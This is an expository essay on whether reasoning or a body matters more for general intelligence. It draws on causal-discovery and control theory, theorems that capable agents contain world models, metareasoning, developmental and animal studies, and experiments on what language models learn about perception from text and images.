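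The gap between 1,023 and 11 comes from the ability to act. Eberhardt and colleagues report that an experimenter who can set only one variable at a time cannot improve on *N* − 1 experiments in the worst case, even by studying each result before choosing the next experiment. That worst case is extreme, because every variable is directly linked to every other and the experimenter happens to start with the variables that influence nothing. In a system with fewer links, reasoning about the observations can replace many of the experiments.

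Their counts assume no hidden common causes, no feedback and no bias in which cases get recorded. If stirring makes lumps and lumps also prompt more stirring, the method fails, because different causal diagrams can produce the same pattern. They conjecture that *N* single-variable experiments or 2 log<sub>2</sub> *N* larger ones would be enough if there are hidden causes. They also assume unlimited data, so a single experiment might require cooking thousands of dinners. Some interventions do not require a body. For example, an online shop can randomise its prices.

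### A knob with no markings

Finding out the state of a system is only part of controlling it. Touchette and Lloyd measure control by the entropy a controller removes, which is how far it narrows down the states the system could end up in. They proved that

Δ*H*<sub>closed</sub> ≤ Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> + *I*(*X*; *C*).

The left side is the entropy that a controller can remove if it observes the system first. Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> is the most it could remove without observing. *I*(*X*; *C*) is the mutual information between the system's state *X* and the controller's state *C*, or how much information, in bits, the choice of action contains about the system. Each bit observed therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond the most it could remove without observing.

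An unmarked stove knob has eight settings and turns round and round in clicks. It is equally likely to be at any setting, so its entropy is 3 bits. However many clicks a blindfolded cook turns it, it is still equally likely to be at any setting, so the cook has removed no entropy. A cook who can see only whether the knob is in its upper or lower half has one bit of information. Turning the knob four clicks whenever it is in the upper half leaves four possible settings, which removes one bit of entropy. A cook who can see the exact setting has all three bits of information and can turn the knob to "off" every time. Touchette and Lloyd's own example is a system with two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it.

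If the knob has a mechanical stop at "off", the blindfolded cook can turn it down seven clicks and be sure that the burner is off. Turning the knob to the stop removes all three bits of uncertainty without any observation, so looking at the knob no longer helps.

Reasoning enters the inequality through *I*(*X*; *C*). Thinking about a glimpse of the knob cannot add information beyond what the glimpse and the cook's prior knowledge already contained. Poor reasoning can waste that information, though, as when a cook looks at the knob and then turns it at random. Better reasoning brings the controller closer to the limit, but once the controller reaches it, only better sensors or effectors will help.

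The limit is strictest for unstable systems. Touchette and Lloyd apply it to chaotic ones, in which small uncertainties keep growing. If every available action lets the uncertainty grow by at least λ bits per step, the controller must observe at least λ bits per step to keep the uncertainty constant. Latency makes this harder. If uncertainty doubles every second, an observation that is five seconds old leaves a range of possible states 32 times as wide as a fresh one does.

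The blind term in the inequality is the most entropy that the effectors could remove without observation from *any* starting distribution, as Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, makes explicit. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be in any of four positions. Lever A moves it from position 1 or 2 to position 1 and leaves it in place if it is in 3 or 4. Lever B moves it from 3 or 4 to 1, from 1 to 3, and from 2 to 4. Pulling either lever blind removes only half a bit. One bit of observation, showing whether the machine is in 1–2 or 3–4, tells the operator which lever will bring it to position 1, and pulling that lever removes both bits. The observation has therefore added one and a half bits of control. This is consistent with the inequality because lever A can remove a full bit blind when the machine is equally likely to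 be in position 1 or 2, so the limit is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. In practice, then, an observation can add more bits of control than it contains if it shows which tool to use.

The inequality covers a single action, and it measures how certain the outcome is, not whether the outcome is good. A burner that is certain to be on full has zero entropy, even though that setting will ruin the sauce. Touchette and Lloyd accept this and call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that later researchers extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions.

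### What a good agent must have learned

The dispute is also about whether something can act well without having learned how its world works. Researchers often answer with the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which supposedly shows that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. Richens and Everitt point out that the actual theorem is much weaker. It shows only that some best controller responds to the system's state in a fixed way, which might be trivial. They prove a result closer to the popular version.

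Richens and Everitt consider an agent that must make a decision after someone intervenes on its environment. The agent is told what has changed but gets no further practice. Its regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. They show that if the agent has no regret under any of a large set of interventions, one can work out from its decisions the full causal diagram, with its probabilities, for everything that affects the payoff. If the agent has a little regret, one can work out an approximate diagram that may lack the weakest links.

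The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a cook can either serve a sauce without checking it, which earns 1 point if it is smooth and loses 1 if it is lumpy, or throw it away for 0 points. Let *p* be the chance that a sauce stays smooth after someone turns up the flame. The cook hears that, with probability *q*, someone has made this sauce perfectly smooth, and that otherwise someone has turned up the flame. The expected payoff of serving it is *q* + (1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1). If a cook with no regret starts serving once *q* passes 1/3, then *p* must be 1/4. With enough questions of this kind, one can recover the whole diagram.

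This matters for learning because an agent's decisions cannot reflect causal knowledge that its training never supplied. Under the bell-curve models, an agent that has seen only the restaurant's records cannot tell whether stirring causes lumps, so it cannot be sure of coping with new rules about stirring, however well it reasons. It needs interventions, its own or someone else's. This is the best mathematical support for the embodiment claim, but it supports a need for interventions, not for a body.

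The theorem assumes an agent that adapts well to interventions on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that less adaptable agents need only part of the causal knowledge. The theorem also covers only decisions that do not change the environment, such as whether to serve a finished sauce, although they expect it to extend to other decisions.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents whose actions do change the environment. They vary the goals instead of the surroundings. A goal of depth *n* is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. If an agent's chance of reaching any goal of depth *n* is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, then anyone who can question it about its choices can estimate the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

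√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with a probability of one half, a flawless agent at depth 51 must contain an estimate of that probability that is within 0.1 of the truth, and at depth 5,001 within 0.01. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one must still contain an estimate within about 0.14 at depth 51.

The method is to offer the agent bets. For example, it can press one button to bet that it will break at most *k* yolks in 100 eggs, or another to bet that it will break more than *k*. A good agent picks the likelier bet, so the value of *k* at which it switches shows how often it expects a yolk to break.

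The theorem requires an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and with rules that stay the same over time. The agent must see the full state, choose without randomness, and look ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that cares only about the next step reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. This exception matters for Brooks's view that the world is its own best model, which Richens and colleagues set out to test. Herbert could do without a model because it had one narrow job, but a robot that could carry out almost any long instruction would have to contain one, even if its designers had not built it in.

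They also tried the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

A "world model" here means information that someone could extract from the agent's choices. An enormous table of correct actions would contain it too, so having a world model need not involve any planning. Under the theorem, the information could come from text, from practice or from the agent's designers. But Richens and colleagues conclude that where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance, the agent must learn as it goes, no faster than it can interact with its surroundings.

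Two later papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. The goals in this proof refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can reach one without noticing. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the world at all. The proof also assumes that the agent can explore at random for an unlimited time. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if taking longer counted against the agent, as it does for any physical robot.

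*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to perform well only on average, not on every goal. The agent must still learn a model, but only of the distinctions that its tasks test. Even a perfect model of this kind leaves open some questions about what would have happened. Suppose sauces turn lumpy half the time on a high flame and half the time on a low one. Perhaps the same batches would turn lumpy on either flame, or perhaps the batches that turn lumpy on high are exactly those that would have turned out smooth on low. Both explanations predict the same result for every experiment because nobody can cook the same batch twice, so neither reasoning nor action can settle such questions without further assumptions.

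### When to stop thinking

Thinking takes time, and the sauce may separate in the meantime. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's rule for this problem gives each possible computation a value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), which applies the rule to language models, calls it the value of computation. It is

(expected payoff of the best action after the computation) − (expected payoff of the best action now) − (cost of the computation).

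The agent keeps carrying out the most valuable computation, and when none has a positive value it stops and acts.

Suppose a cook can thin a bad sauce with water or start again. Adding water is worth 5 points for certain. Starting again is worth 7 if there is time before dinner and 2 if there is not. The chances are even, so starting again is worth 4.5 on average, and a cook who must act now should add water. If the cook first took a minute to calculate whether there is time, the result would be 7 points half the time and 5 the other half, or 6 on average. The calculation is therefore worth doing if the delay loses less than 1 point. If starting again were worth 4.9 at best, the calculation would remove just as much uncertainty but would be worthless, because the cook would add water either way.

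*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that the best policy performs, on average, at most as many computations as the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. In the cook's case, perfect information is worth 1 point, so if each computation subtracts 0.01 points, the best policy averages at most 100 computations. It may sometimes perform more, when the results keep conflicting.

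A simple way to apply the rule is to judge each computation as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this shortcut to play Othello, although they showed that it does not hold in general. The shortcut stops too early when changing a decision takes two discoveries. Suppose adding water is worth 6.5, and starting again is worth 9 if there are enough eggs *and* enough time, and 3 otherwise. Each condition has an independent 50% chance of being met. Learning that there are enough eggs raises the expected value of starting again only to 6, which is still below 6.5, so checking the eggs alone looks pointless, and so does checking the time alone. Checking both raises the expected value of the decision by 0.625, before subtracting the time and effort of checking.

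The shortcut still worked well in Othello. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, refined the program and matched it against a standard search that looked six moves ahead. The refined program won six of eight games while examining 76,371 positions, compared with 4.6 million for the standard search. Eight games are too few to establish which program was stronger, but the roughly sixtyfold reduction in computation is large.

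The same formula can value a physical test, because tasting the sauce also uses resources and may change the decision. An agent can compare a minute of thought with a spoonful of sauce and choose whichever has the higher net value. Tetris players make this kind of trade when they turn a piece on the screen to save mental effort, and researchers have begun to measure it in AI agents. One advantage of thought is that imagining a burnt sauce takes no more resources than imagining a good one. But imagination relies on the agent's existing model, and the rule assumes that the agent can correctly judge what a computation is likely to reveal. A cook who wrongly believes that stirring causes lumps could spend an hour planning how to stir less, when tasting one spoonful would have taught them more.

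## Evidence from people and animals

The mathematical results apply to agents that can already reason, so they don't show how much a mind must act and sense to develop that ability. Because nobody can test this directly by raising a child without a body, researchers study partial cases, such as kittens that cannot walk around, babies who have not yet crawled, children too weak to crawl, and people born blind.

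### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reared ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark and put each pair in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked and pulled the other around, so both saw much the same moving scene. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a glass-topped table with a patterned surface just under the glass on one side and a long drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the carried kittens gave no sign that they could.

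*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up in which each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it was a passenger. Each kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, so the failure can't have come from general fear or ill health.

This experiment supports the embodiment claim less strongly than it seems to. The carried kittens learned less from the same visual input, but other researchers found the experiment hard to replicate, and one team suspected that the carried kittens had simply been bored. The team let some kittens watch toy cars race around a track and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads, which closed a switch. Kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings learned to tell the deep side from the shallow side, while kittens with similar exposure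 to light but nothing to hold their interest did not. This suggests that walking helped mainly by giving the kittens a reason to pay attention to what they saw.

The cliff test also measures what a kitten does, which is only indirect evidence of what it sees. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* raises the possibility that the carried kittens saw the drop but had never learned how to move their legs in response.

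Held's experiments on adults had a similar history. People looked through a prism that shifted everything to one side and tried to mark the corners of a square. They learned to correct their aim if they had moved their own hand while wearing the prism, but not if an experimenter had moved it for them. Several later teams found that people adapted equally well either way, and some found that people adapted without moving at all. Held's critics pointed out that the hand looks as if it is in a different place from where it feels, whoever moves it. If people learn from that mismatch, they need the information but don't need to act.

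### Before and after crawling

Babies of eight or nine months often keep looking for a toy where an adult has repeatedly hidden it, even after watching the adult hide it somewhere else. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reviews evidence that crawling helps babies overcome this error. In one study, the babies were all 8.5 months old, but some could crawl or had used a wheeled baby-walker. When they had to wait three seconds before searching, 76 percent of those with at least nine weeks of experience moving around found the toy, compared with 13 percent of those with none. Babies who crawled on their bellies did no better than babies who could not move around. The researchers suggested that belly crawling takes so much effort that it leaves little attention for the surroundings.

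Two other studies make it less likely that some babies both crawl sooner and search better because their brains mature early. In one, babies in Beijing began moving around two to four months later than is usual in North America. They searched badly until they began moving, then improved with experience, whatever their age when they started. In the other, seven babies with spina bifida, a condition that delays crawling, chose correctly 14 percent of the time before they could crawl and 64 percent afterwards. But these babies were also getting older, and Anderson and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that moving around causes better searching.

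In a controlled experiment on fear of heights, researchers gave some babies who could not yet crawl practice driving a small powered cart with a joystick, and gave others none. They then lowered each baby towards the deep and shallow sides of a visual cliff. Heart rate differed more between the two sides in the babies who had driven. Six-month-olds who cannot crawl already stretch out their arms for the shallow side and not for the deep one, so the cart did not teach the babies to see depth. Babies at this stage can see the drop but don't mind landing on the deep side. Anderson and colleagues think that babies who move themselves come to rely on the visual motion of their surroundings for balance, and that heights become unpleasant because this cue is lost at an edge. The babies in this experiment needed some control over where they went, but a motor could move them in place of their arms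 and legs.

Moving around also changes how other people behave toward a baby. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* notes that babies who walk carry objects to their mothers more often than babies who crawl, and that carers respond differently as babies gain motor skills. When very premature babies practised crawling on a mini-skateboard for eight weeks, their communication scores also improved, according to *Stimulating the motor development of very premature infants*. Some of the benefit of crawling may therefore come from how adults respond to it.

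Researchers disagree about how long the advantage lasts. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière (2014), in *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition*, cite one study in which children who started moving around earlier had better visual and spatial memory far into adulthood. In Oudgenoeg-Paz's own laboratory, the age at which children started moving around did not predict their spatial memory at ages four and six, but how much they explored did.

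### Children who never crawled

Children who have never crawled provide a stronger test. Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Children with type 2, the intermediate form, can usually sit but cannot crawl or walk. Three studies from Rivière's laboratory compared toddlers with type 2 who had never moved around by themselves, even in a powered wheelchair, with healthy children of the same age.

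| Task | Children with SMA | Compared with healthy children |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object under one of several cups after the tray has made a half-turn | 12, aged 21 to 36 months | No difference |
| Find an object after unseen moves among three hiding places | 14, aged 20 to 36 months | Better |
| Understand and use words for spatial relations | 12, aged 24 to 37 months | Equal at understanding, better at using |

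The tray result is weaker than it looks because Rivière's team turned the tray, and crawling may not matter in that version of the task. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which an adult hid a toy under one of two cups and then moved a 33-week-old baby to the other side of the table. Babies who crawled on hands and knees found the toy 72 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for babies who could not crawl. When the adult turned the table instead, crawling made no difference. The other two studies do not have this problem. The children with SMA were especially good with "in front of" and "behind", which are among the hardest prepositions for young children.

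These toddlers show that children can develop good spatial ability without ever moving themselves around. But they are more than two years old on average, whereas the crawling studies tested babies under one, so crawling could still lead most children to develop that ability sooner.

Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest two explanations. One is that the children pay closer attention. In the task with three hiding places, they were slower than healthy children to start reaching on the first trial but not on the second, whereas weak arms would have slowed them on both. The other is that they use language to get adults to act for them. A toddler who cannot fetch a ball has a strong reason to learn the words for where it is, and then sees what happens when somebody goes to get it. The toddler is like the cook on the telephone in the kitchen example, except that the toddler can see the pan. These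 children could not move around, but they could still get others to intervene. They could also see, hear, reach and handle small objects, so they are evidence about having limited movement, not about having no body.

Tests of general intelligence give similar results for older children. A German team led by Alexander von Gontard tested 96 patients with SMA aged 6 to 18, 45 of their healthy siblings, and 59 other healthy children. The patients had normal intelligence, and the adolescents among them scored above the healthy group. Patients with the severe type 1, who normally cannot sit unaided, scored no differently from the other patients. However, *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* reports that 128 of the 261 patients in the original sample had died, most of them with type 1, so the most severely disabled children were largely missing.

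New drugs now keep many of those children alive, and their results vary much more. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies. Overall intelligence was mostly normal in types 2 and 3, with some weakness in working memory and processing speed. In type 1, one group of 22 untreated children had a median IQ of 120 (the average is 100), while 11 of the 20 treated children in another group scored below 85.

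Low scores are hard to interpret. The protein that these patients lack also has functions in the brain, and mice with too little of it form fewer new neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. A low score might reflect damage to the brain, a lack of physical experience, or a test that requires children to point or speak quickly. A high score is easier to interpret because it shows that none of these factors prevented normal intelligence in that child.

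*Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 treated children with type 1 aged 18 to 30 months. Children who were more skilled with their hands had higher cognitive scores (correlation 0.65) and language scores (0.75), but the strength of their larger movements had no significant link with cognition. Perhaps handling objects teaches children more than getting around does. But if the disease affects some children's brains more than others', it could lower hand skill, cognition and language together. The study can't rule this out because, as with the restaurant's records of stirring, nobody intervened to change the children's hand skills.

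### What people born blind know about colour

Blindness removes a sense and leaves movement largely intact. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University asked people about the colours of objects and the reasons for them. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), people born blind expected two bananas to be the same colour and understood why, much as sighted people did. The study tested a view that goes back to the philosopher John Locke, that a blind person could memorise that marigolds are yellow but could never understand colour in any depth.

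Blind people also know how colours relate to one another, such as that red is closer to orange than to green, as *Consensus Paper* reports. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes research in which blind and sighted adults gave nearly identical judgments of the similarity in meaning between words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse". Since nobody can feel or hear a colour, blind people must have learned nearly all of this from language, which is also the only source for an AI model trained purely on text.

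The knowledge that blind people lack is mostly detail. Blind and sighted people agree that elephants are larger than bears and cows, but in one study cited by *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In another, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people differ more over how similar two birds are, such as a crow and a dove, than over how similar two places are, such as a swamp and a bay. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* also found the largest differences for animals.

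A likely reason is that people often mention that elephants are huge but seldom say that a bear is bigger than a cow, because anyone who can see already knows it. This fits Tan and Jaiswal's point that language leaves a lot out. It also suggests that the gaps are particular facts, many of which people could supply just by saying more.

Blind people also learn from bodily experience, not just from language. They have peeled bananas and walked on grass, and can connect new words to those experiences. They also inherit a brain that evolved in animals that could see. People born blind have brain regions specialised for living things, much as sighted people do, even though sight is a major source of knowledge about animals. This specialisation might come from touch and conversation, or from genes. If it comes from genes, blind people benefit from their ancestors' bodily experience, as would a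 child with SMA. An artificial system has no such inheritance unless its designers or its training data supply a substitute.

### Thinking with the hands

All of this evidence concerns how people acquire abilities, not whether adults need their bodies to *use* those abilities. One well-known piece of evidence that they do has failed to replicate. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand. People seemed to respond faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as moving a hand towards themselves after "Andy delivered the pizza to you". Many psychologists took this action-sentence compatibility effect as a sign that understanding a sentence partly consists of simulating the action it describes, which is a version of the constitutive claim.

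*A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect in 18 laboratories with more than 1,000 people and found an average effect close to zero. Both Glenberg and Kaschak took part, so it is hard to blame the result on hostile experimenters. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* cautions against rejecting the effect, because the procedure was complicated and in almost every laboratory some people showed the effect while others showed the reverse. Even if the effect is real, it might not depend on the meaning of the whole sentence. *Sentence-based mental simulations* argues that people might be reacting only to the last words, such as "to you".

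The video game Tetris provides better evidence that people use action to think. Players turn falling pieces and slide them sideways to fill rows. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded every keystroke and found that players turned pieces more often than they needed to, even though time was short. A piece with four possible orientations should need 1.5 turns on average, and players exceeded that. Kirsh and Maglio concluded that many of the turns were epistemic actions, meaning physical actions whose main purpose is to make thinking faster, easier or more reliable.

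A Tetris player can turn a piece by 90 degrees on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds. Kirsh and Maglio estimated that the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds in the head, so turning the piece on the screen was much faster even after they allowed 200 milliseconds for choosing the button. Their estimate comes from a pilot study of only three players, who saw two shapes side by side and pressed a button to show whether they matched. It also seems to include the time spent looking at the shapes and responding, so the mental turn itself was probably quicker. Turning a piece on the screen also saves memory, because the player does not have to hold the turned image in mind while comparing it with the gaps below. Maglio, Wenger and Copeland also discuss the possibility, in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, that seeing a piece in several positions primes the player's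 memory of it.

Some early turns instead helped players identify the piece. A new piece enters from the top one row at a time, so at first the player sees only part of it. Turning it reveals the hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players did this more often when the visible part and its position could belong to more than one kind of piece.

Faster reasoning could replace turning a piece that is fully visible, because the turn gives the player no new facts about its shape. A computer can rotate the shape internally in far less than 100 milliseconds, so it doesn't need to press the key just to see how the piece would look. But when part of a piece is still off the screen and the visible part fits several pieces, no amount of thought can reveal the rest, and the player has to turn the piece or wait.

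### Big brains and useful hands

The reasoning claim also says that a capable body achieves little without good reasoning. Animals offer a rough test because many are strong and agile. Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues gave zoo animals from 39 carnivore species a box sized to the animal, with food inside. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* reports that species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to open it. Manual dexterity did not predict success.

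Songbirds show a similar pattern. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* found that species with larger brains did better on laboratory problems, as did species that had invented new ways of getting food in the wild. A habit of trying new kinds of food did not predict success. Crows and their relatives perform about as well on tests as some primates with much larger brains, and *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* attributes this to their similar numbers of neurons in the relevant part of the brain. Crows work with their beaks and feet, so having hands did not give the primates a clear lead on these tests.

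Researchers still disagree strongly about whether brain size predicts mental ability at all. An animal may also open a box because it keeps trying. *In what sense are dogs special?* mentions that the researchers who tested meerkats suspected that persistence mattered more than intelligence. Raccoons easily solve string-pulling problems to get food, while cats and dogs struggle, but raccoons also have unusually nimble paws. Brains and bodies also evolved together, since a larger brain is more useful to an animal that can manipulate things, so comparisons between species cannot cleanly separate the effects of brain and body.

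The choice of task also favours the reasoning claim. Experimenters build boxes that the animals are physically able to open, because they would learn nothing about problem solving from a box that the animals couldn't open. This makes reasoning the likely bottleneck from the start. Strength or dexterity might have looked more important in a test with a stiff lid or a tiny latch.

Dolphins and whales have large brains but no hands. A bottlenose dolphin's brain weighs about 1.6 kilograms, somewhat more than a human's, and a sperm whale's weighs about 8 kilograms. Some dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, wear sponges on their snouts as they search the seabed for food, but no dolphin has built a machine or kept a written record. If dolphins reason nearly as well as people, they are a good example of how little reasoning changes the world without effectors such as hands. But we don't know that they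 do, because brain size is a poor guide to reasoning ability across such different bodies. Life in the sea also rules out fire, so hands alone might not have led to technology.

Chimpanzees have hands and make simple tools, but their brains are about a third the size of ours, and they have not developed advanced technology either. The two cases suggest that reasoning and the ability to act are complements in producing large effects, although two examples with so many other differences are thin evidence. Dolphins also lack a companion with hands who understands what they ask for, which the toddlers with SMA had.

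## What AI models learn about the world without a body

Studies of people and animals can test the loss of only part of a body or one of the senses. AI developers control everything a model learns from, so they can compare a model trained on text alone with one trained on the same text plus pictures. These experiments are relevant to the first of the three questions, whether a system needs a body to acquire general ability.

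### Colour and direction from text

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the lists for colour words with a scale on which distances match the differences people see. Words for similar-looking colours tended to have similar lists, although the models had learned only from text. The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones, perhaps because people name warm colours more precisely.

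People born blind know much the same about colour. The result doesn't show that a model could link the word "red" to anything outside language. Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a few examples could supply that link in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. They gave models small grids of digits in which a single 1 marked a position, labelled some of them "left", and checked whether the models could then use "right" correctly. They did the same with colour names and the numerical codes that computers use for colours. Smaller models mostly failed, but the largest version of GPT-3 correctly used several words that the examples had not covered. It had apparently learned from text how the words relate to one another, so a few examples were enough for it to connect other words to positions and colour codes.

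A grid of digits is still text, and the world it represents is very simple. But the result weakens Bender and Koller's argument, because it suggests that a model trained on text may need only a little other data to learn what many words refer to.

### What a flower feels like

Touch and movement are harder to learn about from text. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales measured qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, and five measured how much they use particular parts of the body. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023),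 gives the correlations with people's ratings for two of the models. A correlation of 1 means a model ranks the words exactly as people do, and 0 means no relation.

| Scale | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven scales not about senses or movement (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Eleven sensory and movement scales (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Use of feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

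The 2025 study also tested whether a model agreed with an individual person as closely as two people agree with each other. The four models did in 16 of 28 comparisons on the first seven scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. Xu and colleagues conclude that language alone gives a poor grasp of sensation and movement, and that pictures help. GPT-4's largest improvements over GPT-3.5 were mostly on scales that people associate with sight. The same pattern was weaker in Google's two models.

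The evidence that training on pictures made the difference is suggestive at best, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. All six successes on the senses and movement were GPT-4's, including one on taste. People's ratings for taste are almost unrelated to their ratings for sight, so training on pictures is unlikely to explain the success on taste.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, add another reason for doubt. GPT-4o-mini accepts images as well as text, yet its ratings of words for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on a smaller set of examples, which were people's ratings of other words. The correlation between the model's and people's overall pictures of which words involve similar sensations and movements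 rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings instead raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, so the model had not just memorised answers.

The fine-tuned model had no new sensors. People with bodies had supplied the missing information as numbers. It is less clear how much the model learned about the senses and how much about using a rating scale. Fine-tuning on questions and answers about the same subject barely improved its ratings, which suggests that the format mattered a lot.

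Models may also learn things that they don't use. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into types and checked whether each word drew the same types from models as from people. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, while the correlation between two groups of people would be above 0.9. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were no closer to people. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models directly how strongly words involve colour, touch or emotion, the best model's agreement with people was within about 0.1 of people's agreement with each other.

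These studies measure how closely a model resembles people, which is only indirect evidence of what it can do. A system could associate "justice" with different things than people do and still be an excellent judge. The low scores on movement are more worrying for the reasoning claim, because a robot's controller has to identify which parts of the body a task involves.

### Learning to see by reading code

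Text can also prepare a model to see. For *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 language models on different mixtures of text. They then connected each one to a vision encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, and trained the combination on a few million examples with pictures. The main comparisons used the same encoder and picture training for every model, so differences in how well the models answered questions about pictures came from their training text.

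Training on text that describes how things look improved a model's later answers to questions about pictures, but a little of this text was enough. Beyond that, adding code, mathematics and science helped more than adding further visual description, and results kept improving until these subjects made up about three quarters of the text. The best mixture found in a search had about 60 percent reasoning text and 15 percent visual description.

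The effects were modest. Average scores in that search ranged from 30.7 to 32.7 percent. Han and colleagues also trained two larger models on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) each. The model with more reasoning text scored 38.6 percent on the visual tests, compared with 37.3 percent for the one whose text they had chosen for language ability alone.

The benefit also depended on the kind of question. With all three vision encoders that Han and colleagues tried, more reasoning text improved answers to questions that require inference, such as science problems with diagrams. Recognising things and reading labels depended much more on the encoder and on training with pictures. Later experiments showed a similar split. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), extra training on written reasoning improved a model's scores on visual reasoning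 but did little for visual questions about plain facts. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports that text-only training made a model's perception worse, and recommends finishing with a smaller amount of training on sound and video.

Reasoning learned from text therefore replaces some of the visual training a model would otherwise need, but not all of it, because every model that Han and colleagues compared in this way had trained on pictures before the test.

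### What pictures and robots add

Other researchers have tested whether pictures, in turn, improve reasoning in words. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same 250 billion tokens of text, adding up to 75 billion tokens of pictures and accompanying text for some of them. The average score on 16 tests of language, knowledge, mathematics and programming was about the same with or without the added data.

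The exception was spatial reasoning. The models trained with pictures did better at questions about mazes and maps described entirely in words, and the advantage grew with model size. But they needed about 5 to 17 percent more total computation to predict text as well as the text-only models, depending on how many pictures were in their training data. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore give up a little language ability to gain some spatial ability.

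*More Than Seeing* (2026) makes it less likely that the improvement came from the extra text that accompanied the pictures. It compares training with and without the visual content, and finds that the content itself helps with spatial questions in text while leaving general language ability about the same. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity linked to vision and removes it while the models work on text. The models got worse at spatial problems but not at logical ones, so they had been using something learned from pictures to reason about space.

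Some benefits of training on images are unrelated to the physical world. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) trained a model on images of documents, and the gains came mainly from figures, equations and tables that software loses when it converts a page to plain text.

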